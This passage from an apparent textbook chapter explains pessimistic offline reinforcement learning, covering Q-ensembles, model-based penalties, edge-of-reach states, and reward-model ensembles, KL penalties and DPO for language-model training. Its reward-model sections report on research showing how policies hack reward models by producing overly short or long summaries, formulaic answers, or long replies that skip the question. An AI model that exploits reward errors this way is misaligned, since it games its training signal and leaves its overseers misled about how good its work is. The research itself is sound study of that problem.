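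When an action has several dimensions, each network's slope has a direction, and cosine similarity measures how closely two slopes' directions match. It is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. An and colleagues prove that if every pair of slopes has a similarity close to 1, the networks must nearly agree along at least one direction away from the recorded action. Their second method, the ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC), therefore adds the similarity between pairs of slopes at recorded actions to the training loss, weighted by η.

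With 50 networks and no diversity term, the method scored 7.3 on the hopping robot's mediocre data and 2.3 on its expert data. With η = 1, it scored 101.6 and 110.1. EDAC averaged 85.2 over all 18 datasets, about the same as SAC-N, and never used more than 50 networks. It also did better on a small dataset of people manipulating a pen for 5,000 steps, scoring 52.1 against 9.5 for SAC-N and 25.8 for behavioural cloning. More diversity hurt on the hopping robot's random data, where the score fell from 25.3 without the term to 6.7 with η = 1. An and colleagues tuned both η and the number of networks.

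The ensemble also has to disagree more about unfamiliar actions than about recorded ones. When An and colleagues instead rewarded disagreement about the values of recorded actions, the value estimates either exploded or were far too low. In one such run on a walking robot, the ensemble's standard deviation was 10.6 for recorded actions and 15.1 for random ones. EDAC's figures were 1.2 and 10.5, which makes unfamiliar actions much easier to identify.

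In 2022, Chenjia Bai and colleagues proposed pessimistic bootstrapping, which subtracts the spread explicitly. Each network's target uses its own value for the next action, minus a multiple of the ensemble's spread for that action. Training also samples actions from the current policy in recorded states and moves each network's estimate for them towards a target equal to its current estimate minus a multiple of the spread. If a network values a 60-unit dose at 80 and the spread is 20, a multiple of 1 gives a new target of 60. CQL would base the reduction on how rarely clinicians gave the dose, even if the networks agreed about its effect.

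### Errors that every member shares

None of these penalties can correct a mistake that all the networks make. Suppose ten networks overstate the value of a dose by 3 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.5. Their minimum overstates the true value by an average of 3 − 1.54 × 0.5, or about 2.2. With 500 networks the minimum would still be about 1.5 too high, and it would take about 600 million to bring it down to the true value on average.

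Disagreement reveals only the part of the error that differs between members. Shared errors are likely because the members usually have the same design and learn from the same records. For example, all ten networks may extend the same rising curve to a dose of 60 units. This error is epistemic, but disagreement does not reveal it because the networks agree.

An and colleagues checked their penalty by comparing recorded actions with random ones, and taking the minimum across the networks lowered the estimates for random actions much more. A trained policy is a harder test because it is trained to choose actions whose lowest estimate is high, and among unfamiliar actions those tend to be the ones that all the networks overestimate.

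### Common and independent targets

SAC-N and EDAC train all their networks towards the same pessimistic target, which is common in online and offline learning. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) showed that sharing a target can remove the disagreement these methods depend on, and can even raise the final estimate.

For example, suppose three networks each fit a straight line through two recorded doses, 5 and 10 units. All three have a target of 70 for the 10-unit dose, but their estimates of what follows the 5-unit dose differ, so their targets for it are 57, 60 and 63. If each network uses its own targets, the three lines reach 83, 80 and 77 at 15 units. The estimates still differ at that dose, and the lowest is 77.

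If all three instead use the lowest target, 57, every line reaches 83 at a dose that nobody recorded. The networks' predictions for that dose are now identical, and the supposedly pessimistic estimate is higher than the original average of 80, because lowering one end of a line raises the other.

Ghasemipour and colleagues proved a general version for infinitely wide neural networks. When the networks share targets, the algorithm computes their spread at each step. The way the networks generalise can then give that spread a negative weight, turning the penalty into a bonus. With independent targets, each network carries its own errors through all the steps, and the algorithm computes the spread only at the end. Because a standard deviation can't be negative, the result never exceeds the ensemble's average, but that average may still be too high if the networks share an error.

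They also looked for the effect in 1,000 randomly generated problems with linear models, 30-dimensional states and actions, and 25 records each. After they discarded the problems in which the updates could diverge, 221 of the remaining runs gave an optimistic bonus for at least one record.

Model standard-deviation gradients (MSG) trains each network in the ensemble towards its own target, r + γQᵢ(s′, a′), and trains the policy to maximise the ensemble's mean Q-value minus four or eight standard deviations. It can also add a CQL-style term to the loss.

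The table shows scores on the D4RL mazes, with each dataset worth up to 100.

| Mazes | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze, first dataset | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large maze, second dataset | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |
| Total of all six datasets | 304 | 378 | 446 | 502 |

When Ghasemipour and colleagues changed two lines of code to replace the independent targets with shared ones, the method failed completely in the harder mazes, whether it used 4 networks or 64. This comparison isolates the effect of the targets better than the table does, because the table's MSG scores come from the best of eight settings for each task, while its CQL and IQL scores come from earlier papers.

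Common targets can work on the locomotion tasks, where training four networks on a common minimum did about as well as MSG. With 64 networks, the common-minimum method did worse on 7 of 12 datasets. This drop is hard to reconcile with the results for SAC-N, which also uses a common minimum and needed hundreds of networks to do well on one of the same robots. The two implementations differ in other ways, so the targets may not be the whole explanation. An and colleagues did not test SAC-N in the mazes.

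Ensembles trained on independent targets still need varied data. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that MSG could need its CQL-style term when the dataset contained only expert behaviour. They suggest that networks cannot predict a useful range of values for bad actions if they have never seen any. The term also helped on robots whose motion is chaotic, where a small departure from the data can badly hurt performance.

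### Cheaper ensembles

With 64 separate networks, MSG ran at about a ninth of the speed of a single network, so Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three designs from supervised learning that need less computation. In the simplest, all members share every layer except the last, and a 64-member ensemble ran eight times as fast as 64 separate networks. These designs did reasonably well on locomotion but failed in the mazes for most settings. Members that share most of a network probably also share most of its errors, which may explain the failures, although the experiments did not test this directly.

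In *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026) measure uncertainty as half the gap between two Q-networks' estimates. Many algorithms already train two Q-networks, so this adds none. They shift the policy's action a limited distance in the direction that raises the mean estimate minus this half-gap, and use the shifted action in training. They report that this improved TD3+BC and a second method on D4RL. However, two estimates measure spread poorly. If their errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the half-gap is below 0.1 about 11% of the time. An optimiser may then find actions that look certain because two poor estimates happen to match.

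Gaussian processes avoid this problem because their uncertainty grows with distance from the data. They outperformed ensembles in Rudner and colleagues' robot-hand experiment, but they train more slowly.

### Ensembles of reward models

A reward model scores a language model's responses. It usually learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, and the language model then trains to earn high scores. Past some point, the predicted reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, a problem called overoptimisation. Using several reward models might prevent this if they make different mistakes.

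*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) compares three ways to combine the scores from an ensemble of reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four of five reward models give response A a score of 0 and the fifth gives it 5, while all five give response B 0.8. A ranks higher by the mean, 1.0 to 0.8, but B ranks higher by the minimum, 0.8 to 0. The variance of A's scores is 4, so subtracting half the variance from the mean lowers A's combined score to −1, which is below the score any single model gave it.

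Human labels are expensive, so Coste and colleagues used a larger "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, instead of people, to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained five smaller reward models on the same labels. These models shared the same pretraining, in which a language model first learns from a large body of text. They differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, in which they then learned to score responses.

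Coste and colleagues tested ensembles with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score. They went up to n = 12,500, a KL divergence of at most about 8.4 nats from the original model. A 44-million-parameter ensemble improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 75% with noisy (flipped) labels and about 30% with clean ones. Neither using the ensemble's minimum score nor penalising variance among its members' scores led to overoptimisation. Using the mean score did when labels were noisy, because one badly mistaken member can still raise the mean.

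They also trained the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes small updates. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the KL penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. Four or five reward models were enough in most cases, far fewer than SAC-N needed, although the two tasks are very different.

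During PPO with noisy labels, the variance between reward models rose to about 2.5 times its starting level when the policy maximised the mean reward, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. Judging by the gold scores, avoiding disagreement seems to have helped here. A user without a gold model could not tell this from low variance alone, because the policy could also have found responses that every reward model overrates.

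### Reward errors that survive

The gold model in this experiment both supplied the labels and scored the results, so any bad behaviour it rewarded would count as success. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) instead used human preferences for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For a third task, they trained models to judge whether a summary was faithful to its source. They also asked whether reward models make more varied errors if their pretraining differs.

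To find out, they pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each network five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for every task and size.

These models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. The largest ones predicted the preferred summary 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time, at every size and on both human-preference tasks.

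Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick the best of several responses, then scored that response with the others. Models that shared the first model's pretraining overrated the response, scoring it much higher than models with different pretraining did, and larger models did not close the gap. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed, like Coste and colleagues' five models, therefore misses errors that come from pretraining.

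The same experiments measured disagreement on optimised responses, which are a more relevant test than random inputs. As PPO trained a policy against one reward model, the reward models' rankings of its responses increasingly differed. These differences grew most when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining. Disagreement therefore responds to this kind of optimisation, at least when the policy is exploiting one model's particular errors.

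Combining scores requires a common zero point, which comparisons do not supply. One reward model might score two responses 1 and 2, and another might score them 101 and 102. The preference is the same, but the minimum would always come from the first model. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls both pairs towards −0.5 and 0.5. They then tried the mean, the median, the mean minus one standard deviation, and the minimum. The minimum generally did worse than the others.

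Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than a single reward model. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, the exploitation of reward-model errors to earn high scores. Policies wrote overly short summaries when trained for factual accuracy and overly long ones when trained for summary quality. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

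Two of the paper's examples show why an ensemble corrects some errors but not others. In one, a single reward model gave a positive score to an off-topic reply, and the other members' scores corrected the error. In the other, every member gave a positive score to a long reply that did not answer the question. If the preference data make length look like a sign of quality, changing the random seed adds no evidence against that association. Data in which people reject long, unhelpful replies would address this error more directly.

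Varied pretraining also takes a lot of compute, since each ensemble member needs its own pretraining run. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that even ensembles of fine-tuned models add memory and computation, and proposes an uncertainty estimate that works with any single trained reward model. With this estimate, more users could apply a penalty, but they could not compare models from different pretraining runs, as Eisenstein and colleagues did.

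## Pessimism about a learned model of the environment

Records don't show what follows a dose that no clinician gave, but a model of the environment can predict it. The model, often called a dynamics model or world model, takes a state and an action and predicts the reward and the next state. For insulin, it would take a patient's glucose reading and a dose and predict the reading an hour later. A policy can then train on simulated patients and try doses that aren't in the records. But the policy can also learn to take advantage of the model's errors, a problem researchers call model exploitation.

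### The base procedure

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a procedure that many of these methods share:

1. Fit an ensemble of dynamics models to the recorded steps.
2. Pick states from the dataset and simulate k steps from each one, with the current policy choosing the actions. Each simulated sequence is a rollout.
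3. Train the policy and its Q-function on a mixture of simulated and recorded steps, usually with soft actor-critic.
4. Go back to the second step with the updated policy.

In the original experiments on simulated robots, each rollout lasted k = 1 or 5 steps, although an episode can last 1,000. Rollouts are kept short because each prediction builds on the one before, so errors compound. If a model overstates glucose by 2% at every step, the simulated reading is 10% too high after 5 steps and more than seven times the true one after 100. Starting from recorded states lets short rollouts cover the later parts of an episode as well as its beginning.

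### Four safeguards

Model-based offline policy optimisation, which Yu and colleagues introduced in *MOPO* (2020), lowers the simulated reward wherever the model is uncertain. The policy trains on

r − λ u(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 2, an hour with a reward of 1 counts as 0.96 if the uncertainty is 0.02, and as −0.2 if it is 0.6.

The penalties carry back to earlier steps, as in pessimistic value iteration. If u bounds the model's error, the learned policy can do about as well as any policy that stays where u is small. Yu and colleagues add that if the model is perfect, so that u is zero everywhere, the method recovers the optimal policy.

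MOReL, the method of Kidambi and colleagues, instead classifies each state-action pair as known or unknown. In the practical version that *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes, each model in the ensemble predicts the next state, and the algorithm finds the largest distance between any two predictions. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the rollout moves to a permanent HALT state with a negative reward. Suppose three models predict glucose readings of 6.0, 6.1 and 6.3 after a dose of 10 units, and 1.5, 3.0 and 5.5 after 60 units. The largest gaps are 0.3 and 4.0, so with a threshold of 1 the rollout continues after 10 units and halts after 60.

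The HALT reward has to be low enough that the policy avoids the HALT state. If a robot gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, never arriving is worth −100 at a discount of 0.99, so a HALT state worth 0 would attract the policy. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a newer method that ends rollouts in unreliable regions with a value of 0, and contrasts this with the large negative reward often used with MOReL's HALT state.

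The difference between MOPO and MOReL can matter, although *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats them as otherwise similar. Under MOPO, a policy can cross an uncertain region if the reward beyond it outweighs the penalties on the way, whereas MOReL's rollouts stop at the region's border. Inside the known region, MOReL's policy may still visit states that never occur in the data, provided the models' predictions for them agree. In *MOReL* (2020), Kidambi and colleagues present this ability to generalise as the main reason for using a model, and prove that no offline algorithm can improve on their performance bound in the worst case.

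COMBO applies the idea of conservative Q-learning to simulated data. It lowers value estimates for simulated states and actions outside the dataset. This method needs no explicit estimate of uncertainty (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026, *RENEW*).

RAMBO trains the policy and the model against each other. The policy is trained to raise the simulated return, and the model is trained to lower it while remaining consistent with the records. If the records contain no information about a 60-unit dose, the model can predict that it causes a dangerous fall in glucose, and the policy learns to avoid that dose.

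*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) collects published scores for 12 D4RL locomotion datasets. MOPO averages 70.3, RAMBO 68.9 and COMBO 66.8. All three beat CQL, which averages 61.6, but EDAC averages 76.0 without a model of the environment.

### Measuring the model's uncertainty

MOPO's guarantee requires u to bound the model's true error, which nobody can check outside the data. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that Yu and colleagues tried only one substitute in practice. Each network in their ensemble predicts a standard deviation along with the next state, and u is based on the largest of these.

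A predicted deviation includes both epistemic uncertainty and the variation among patients who received the same dose, so MOPO can penalise a familiar dose. MOReL avoids this problem by using the disagreement between average predictions. This disagreement also seems to follow the true error fairly well in at least one case. On a dataset for a running robot, Ni and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.80 between disagreement and the error accumulated in a rollout, where 1 would mean that the two always rank predictions in the same order.

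*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu et al., 2021) tests several other ensemble-based measures inside MOPO and lists differences between the original papers and their code. MOReL's code has no HALT state, uses a very different penalty for halting, and seems to hard-code the reward function rather than learn it. MOPO's code trains its models on one measure of fit and validates them on another. The original benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence about which method's rule, as described in its paper, works better.

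Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, trained walking policies for a four-legged robot with several values of the penalty weight λ, using the combination of MOPO's penalty and PPO from *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025). As λ increased from zero, the policies visited states where the learned model was less uncertain and earned less reward in that model. The gap between this imagined reward and the reward in a conventional physics simulator also shrank.

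A small gap means that the model predicts the policy's reward accurately, but the policy may still be bad. For example, a robot that stood still might have almost no gap. Measuring the gap also requires a trustworthy simulator, which a user with only a dataset may not have.

### What happens when the model is perfect

Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true dynamics of the simulated robots and changed nothing else. This removes the uncertainty about the dynamics, so the penalties in MOPO and MOReL become zero. So does the penalty in MOBILE, a stronger successor that measures how much the ensemble's models disagree about the Bellman target. All three methods then reduce to the same base procedure with no penalty, so one set of runs tests them all.

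The table gives their D4RL scores. The last column is for reach-aware value learning (RAVL), their own remedy.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopping robot, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopping robot, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walking robot, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
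| Walking robot, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walking robot, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |
| Running robot, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Running robot, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Running robot, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |

MOBILE lost more than 80% of its score on five of the nine datasets. The running robot's scores fell much less, so the abstract's claim that existing methods "completely fail" is too broad. The score of 72.2 for that robot's medium data may also be a misprint, since it repeats the figure in the next row and does not match the 7% drop printed beside it.

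Sims and colleagues also blended the learned model with the true one in different proportions on the walking robot's medium-expert data. MOPO failed as the model became more accurate, even though they retuned λ.

### Why short rollouts inflate values

Suppose that states are positions on a line and the records cover positions 0 to 10. Each action moves the agent by at most one position, and rollouts last three steps. The failure then develops as follows:

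1. A rollout that starts at 10 and moves right three times ends at 13. No rollout can reach 13 any sooner.
2. The algorithm stores each simulated step as a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Position 13 appears only as a next state, because the rollout stops there.
3. The Bellman update for position 12 uses the estimated value of position 13 in its target. But no stored step starts from 13, so no update ever corrects that estimate.
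4. If the network happens to value position 13 at 500 and the rewards on the way are 0, the updates raise the values of moving right to 495 at position 12, 490 at 11 and 485 at 10.
5. The policy learns to head for 13. More rollouts now end there, but none continues from it, so the policy never finds out what position 13 is worth.

Position 12 does not cause this problem because, although a rollout from 9 may end there, a rollout from 10 can pass through it on the second step and continue. Sims and colleagues call states like 13 edge-of-reach states: some policy can reach them at step k, but no policy can reach them earlier. When outcomes are random, the definition allows a very small probability of reaching them earlier.

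The false value can also keep growing. Because positions 12 and 13 are neighbours, raising the network's estimate at 12 usually raises its estimate at 13 too, which raises the target for 12 again. The earlier example of two states with values w and 2w showed the same kind of runaway growth.

A simulator lets the policy try any action from a state where the rollout continues, but not from the state where the rollout ends. Short rollouts therefore replace extrapolation to unfamiliar actions with extrapolation to unfamiliar states.

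Exploitation of errors in the model's predicted rewards cannot explain the failure. Without a penalty, Q-values on the walking robot's medium-expert data grew beyond 10¹⁰, even with a learned model. At a discount of 0.99, Q-values that large would require rewards of about 10⁸ per step, but the simulated and true rewards both averaged 3.96.

A small experiment tested the explanation more directly. An agent moved around a plane from a random point in a square, and its rollouts followed the true dynamics for 10 steps instead of the full 30. Performance improved for about 25 epochs (rounds of data collection and training). The policy then began to head for states it had not yet visited, and after about 160 epochs it was reaching the edge. It ended up heading for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. When Sims and colleagues repeated the training with correct Q-values for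 edge-of-reach states, the agent learned successfully, although the correction affected only 0.4% of the states that came up in training.

Anyone with a perfect simulator could run full-length episodes, which is ordinary online learning, and the edge would disappear. The danger comes from combining short rollouts with a safeguard that weakens as the model improves, not from accuracy itself. The experiment did not test COMBO. Sims and colleagues expect it to fail in the same way, but its penalty acts on value estimates and would not automatically vanish with a perfect model.

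### Penalising values at the edge

RAVL replaces the penalty on model uncertainty with the lowest value from an ensemble of Q-functions, and also uses EDAC's diversity term. Edge-of-reach states are absent from the Q-functions' training inputs, so the ensemble's estimates for them should differ. In the small experiment, the estimates differed much more for these states than for others.

The same penalty restricts the policy less in RAVL than in EDAC. EDAC trains on recorded actions, so it penalises a policy for choosing different ones. RAVL trains on rollouts of the current policy, which include the policy's own actions, so the penalty falls mainly on unfamiliar states. The policy can therefore differ much more from what the clinicians usually did.

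With the true dynamics, RAVL scored at least 76 on all nine datasets. With learned models, it averaged 77.3 on the 12 locomotion datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 76.0 for EDAC, and it needed only 10 Q-functions on 11 of the 12. However, all of its Q-functions share one pessimistic target, a design that Ghasemipour and colleagues found could remove useful disagreement.

Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier penalties worked largely by accident, because models tend to be uncertain at edge-of-reach states. The correlations between MOPO's penalty and RAVL's are consistent with this but modest (0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets), and the vanishing penalties and exploding values are stronger evidence.

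The RAVL paper also acknowledges that dynamics models for the main benchmarks are highly accurate, so the edge problem dominates there. Elsewhere, model errors may matter just as much, and the paper leaves open how to balance the two. Its tests on robots that learn from images kept a penalty on model uncertainty because it improved performance. RAVL's penalty alone would probably not be enough for a model of insulin response fitted to a few hundred patients.

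### Averaging over plausible models

Ni and colleagues question whether the policy needs any deliberate pessimism. Their method, NEUBAY (from "neutral Bayesian"), treats the models in an ensemble as samples of what the environment might be like and trains the policy to do well on average across them.

They illustrate the idea with two slot-machine arms and episodes of 100 pulls. Arm 0 pays out half the time. The dataset contains only pulls of arm 0, so it gives no information about arm 1. In an ensemble of reward models trained on this dataset, the predictions disagreed about ten times as much for arm 1 as for arm 0.

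Suppose the average predictions are 0.5 for arm 0 and 0.6 for arm 1, with disagreements of 0.03 and 0.3. Subtracting the disagreement from each prediction gives scores of 0.47 and 0.30, so the agent pulls arm 0. It makes the same choice whenever the penalty is more than about 0.37 times the disagreement. The agent then never pulls arm 1, so it never learns how often that arm gives a reward, even if it does so every time.

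NEUBAY trains a policy with memory. Each training rollout uses the same model from the ensemble from start to finish, so arm 1 is consistently good in some rollouts and consistently bad in others. The policy learns to try the arm first and then commit to a choice based on the results.

A simple version of this strategy pulls arm 1 ten times and keeps it only if it pays at least six times. If arm 1 pays 80% of the time, the expected total is 79 payouts, compared with 50 for an agent that never leaves arm 0. If arm 1 pays 20% of the time, the expected total is 47. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the average is 60, but this gain depends on the assumption about which rates are likely. For an arm with no records, the spread of an ensemble's predictions depends on how the networks are initialised and how they generalise, so it may be a poor guide to which payout rates are likely.

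The strategy also requires that a few bad trials do little harm. Ten losing pulls cost about three payouts, but one dose of 60 units could kill a patient. Ni and colleagues recommend restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

### Why NEUBAY needs long rollouts

Without a penalty, NEUBAY has to control overestimation in some other way. Over a simulated rollout of H steps, repeated Bellman updates give the starting action the target

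r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴ Q(last state and action).

The rewards in the target come from the model, and the last term comes from the Q-function, which is more prone to overestimation. If the Q-function is 100 too high at the end of the rollout, then at a discount of 0.99 this adds 95 to the target after 5 steps, 37 after 100 and less than 1 after 500. But a longer rollout also adds more of the model's own errors to the target. If the model overstates every reward by 0.01, the total reward error approaches 1 as the rollout gets longer.

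Long rollouts are useful only if the predictions stay reasonable. NEUBAY's models use layer normalisation, which rescales the activations inside a network and here limits how far one prediction can move the state. The distance from the starting state can therefore grow at most in proportion to the number of steps. In a test without layer normalisation, the simulated states diverged after about 10 steps.

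NEUBAY also stops a rollout when the models disagree too much. The default threshold is the largest disagreement found in the dataset. NEUBAY uses the Q-function's estimate at the stopping point, whereas MOReL treats that point as a bad outcome. In most tasks with 1,000-step episodes, at least a quarter of the rollouts ran for 64 steps or more, and the longest ran for 256 to 1,000.

Stricter thresholds performed much worse, even though they seem more cautious. When Ni and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 99th percentile of disagreement in the data, the average locomotion score fell from 80.1 to 45.1, and at the 90th percentile it fell to 22.5. Rollouts became shorter, and the value estimates rose far above the actual returns. This agrees with the edge-of-reach result, which also came from short rollouts without a penalty.

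### Results on 33 datasets

The table compares NEUBAY's average scores with those of the best competing method on each benchmark. For the robot hand and the mazes, it includes only competitors that use a model of the environment. NeoRL is a locomotion benchmark with narrower data than D4RL.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
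| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY set new records on seven datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. Its results depended strongly on the kind of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. Ni and colleagues emphasise its strength on low-quality data, as in the slot-machine example, but it succeeded most often on the datasets with moderate coverage.

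They also added a penalty to NEUBAY without changing anything else. On D4RL locomotion, a small weight made almost no difference to the average score (79.8 or 80.4, compared with 80.1 without a penalty), but weights of 1 and 5 reduced it to 73.1 and 57.4. Heavy penalties made performance much worse on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets. The best weight differed between datasets, however, and on the hopping robot's medium data a well-chosen weight raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

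Adding penalties made the poor maze results worse, so a lack of penalties doesn't explain them. Ni and colleagues attribute the results to narrow data and frequent contact with surfaces, which make the dynamics hard to model, and to rewards that are too rare to guide exploration. They also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, as is common on these benchmarks.

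### Improving the model itself

Penalties and cut-offs limit the damage from a model's errors but do not correct them. Even a system that can collect new data may not correct them if it acts conservatively, because it gathers little data in the uncertain regions it avoids. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this point about imitation learning in *Beyond Conservatism*.

Training a model on rollouts that grow longer as it improves can get more from a fixed dataset. Zymla and colleagues feed a model's predictions back into it for up to 32 steps and train it by comparing those predictions with the recorded data. Early in training, predictions late in a rollout are mostly accumulated error, so their method stops a rollout once five prediction heads (separate output networks on a shared base) disagree by more than a fixed threshold, but never before the fourth step.

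On the four-legged robot, this approach reached the accuracy of training with 32 steps throughout, using 72% fewer rollout steps. Its final error over 160 steps was 0.389, compared with 0.429 for fixed 32-step training and 0.458 for fixed 8-step training. The 8-step model was the most accurate over 32 steps, with an error of 0.274, compared with 0.288 and 0.314 for the other two, but its errors grew faster afterwards.

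When Zymla and colleagues replayed the same schedule of rollout lengths without measuring uncertainty, the model was just as accurate, so measuring uncertainty had helped only by finding a good schedule. The better model did not clearly lead to better policies.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose using human judgement to repair a model. People often notice physical impossibilities, such as an agent walking through a wall, even if they could not demonstrate the task themselves. In their method, RENEW, a judge compares two simulated steps and picks the more realistic one. Asking the judge which step is better for the task could make the model worse, because an agent that walks through a wall reaches its goal sooner.

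Suppose the model assigns probability 0.3 to a step through the wall and 0.1 to a realistic step in which the wall stops the agent. It then predicts that the judge will prefer the realistic step with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. If the judge does prefer it, training raises its probability relative to the other step's. RENEW mostly collects labels for states where the members of an ensemble disagree, to avoid labeling steps that the model already predicts well.

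With 1,600 labels, RENEW raised the accuracy of predicted steps in a 10 × 10 maze from 87.6% to 97.2%, while choosing the questions at random raised it to 93.2%. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, even 100,000 labels on randomly chosen questions made the model slightly worse, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third. Learning a model from preferences alone took about a million labels to match 1,000 recorded steps.

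In these experiments, a program that knew the true next state acted as the judge instead of a human, and the main results measure prediction errors, not whether a policy trained in the repaired model performs better. RENEW may also collect few judgments about errors that all the models share. It suits visible mistakes better than subtle ones, because most people can see that an agent has passed through a wall, but few could tell which of two simulated glucose readings is more realistic.

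## Reward models and reference policies in language-model training

The judges in RENEW compare a model's predictions, while the reward models used in language-model training learn from people's choices between responses. Here the language model is the policy, the prompt is the state, and a complete response is the action. The task ends after one response, so there is no bootstrapping, but the policy can still find responses that the reward model scores too highly. The usual safeguard is a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

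### The penalised objective

The standard way to fit a reward model assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers response a to response b is

exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))),

where r is the true reward. If a is worth 2 and b is worth 1, people choose a 73% of the time. Training adjusts a neural network r̂ until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

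The next stage trains the policy π to maximise

average r̂ over the policy's responses − β × KL divergence of π from π_ref.

The reference policy, π_ref, is often the same language model before this stage, when it had only learned to imitate example responses. A reward model should be most reliable on responses like those in its training data, which often come from the reference policy. The penalty, weighted by β, therefore discourages the policy from moving away from such responses.

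*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual implementation, in which the reward model scores the finished response and the penalty applies to each token (a word or part of a word) as the policy generates it. The penalty for a token is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. With β = 0.1, a token with probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.05 under the reference receives a penalty of 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23.

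The objective has an exact solution:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z,

where y is a response and Z is a number, different for each prompt, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Say the reference policy gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a detailed one 10% of the time, and their scores are 0 and 1. The best policy gives the detailed answer 23% of the time at β = 1 and 94% of the time at β = 0.2. At β = 0.1, one extra point of score multiplies the odds of a response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

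### Direct preference optimisation

Rearranging the solution gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r̂(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

Every policy therefore corresponds to a reward function. The last term is the same for any two responses to one prompt, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used this fact in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which replaces r̂ with the logarithm of the probability ratio and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. If β is 0.1 and the policy has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, the implied reward difference is 0.14, and the implied chance that someone prefers the first response is 53%. Further training would increase the reward difference.

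DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but it still has to extrapolate. The training comparisons contain only a few of the possible responses, and the probabilities of the rest depend on how the network generalises.

### The overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can optimise a learned reward before the true reward falls. They introduced the design that Coste and colleagues later used for ensembles, in which a "gold" reward model replaces human labellers. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimised a language model against each proxy.

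The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two simple formulas fit the results:

- best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b ln d)

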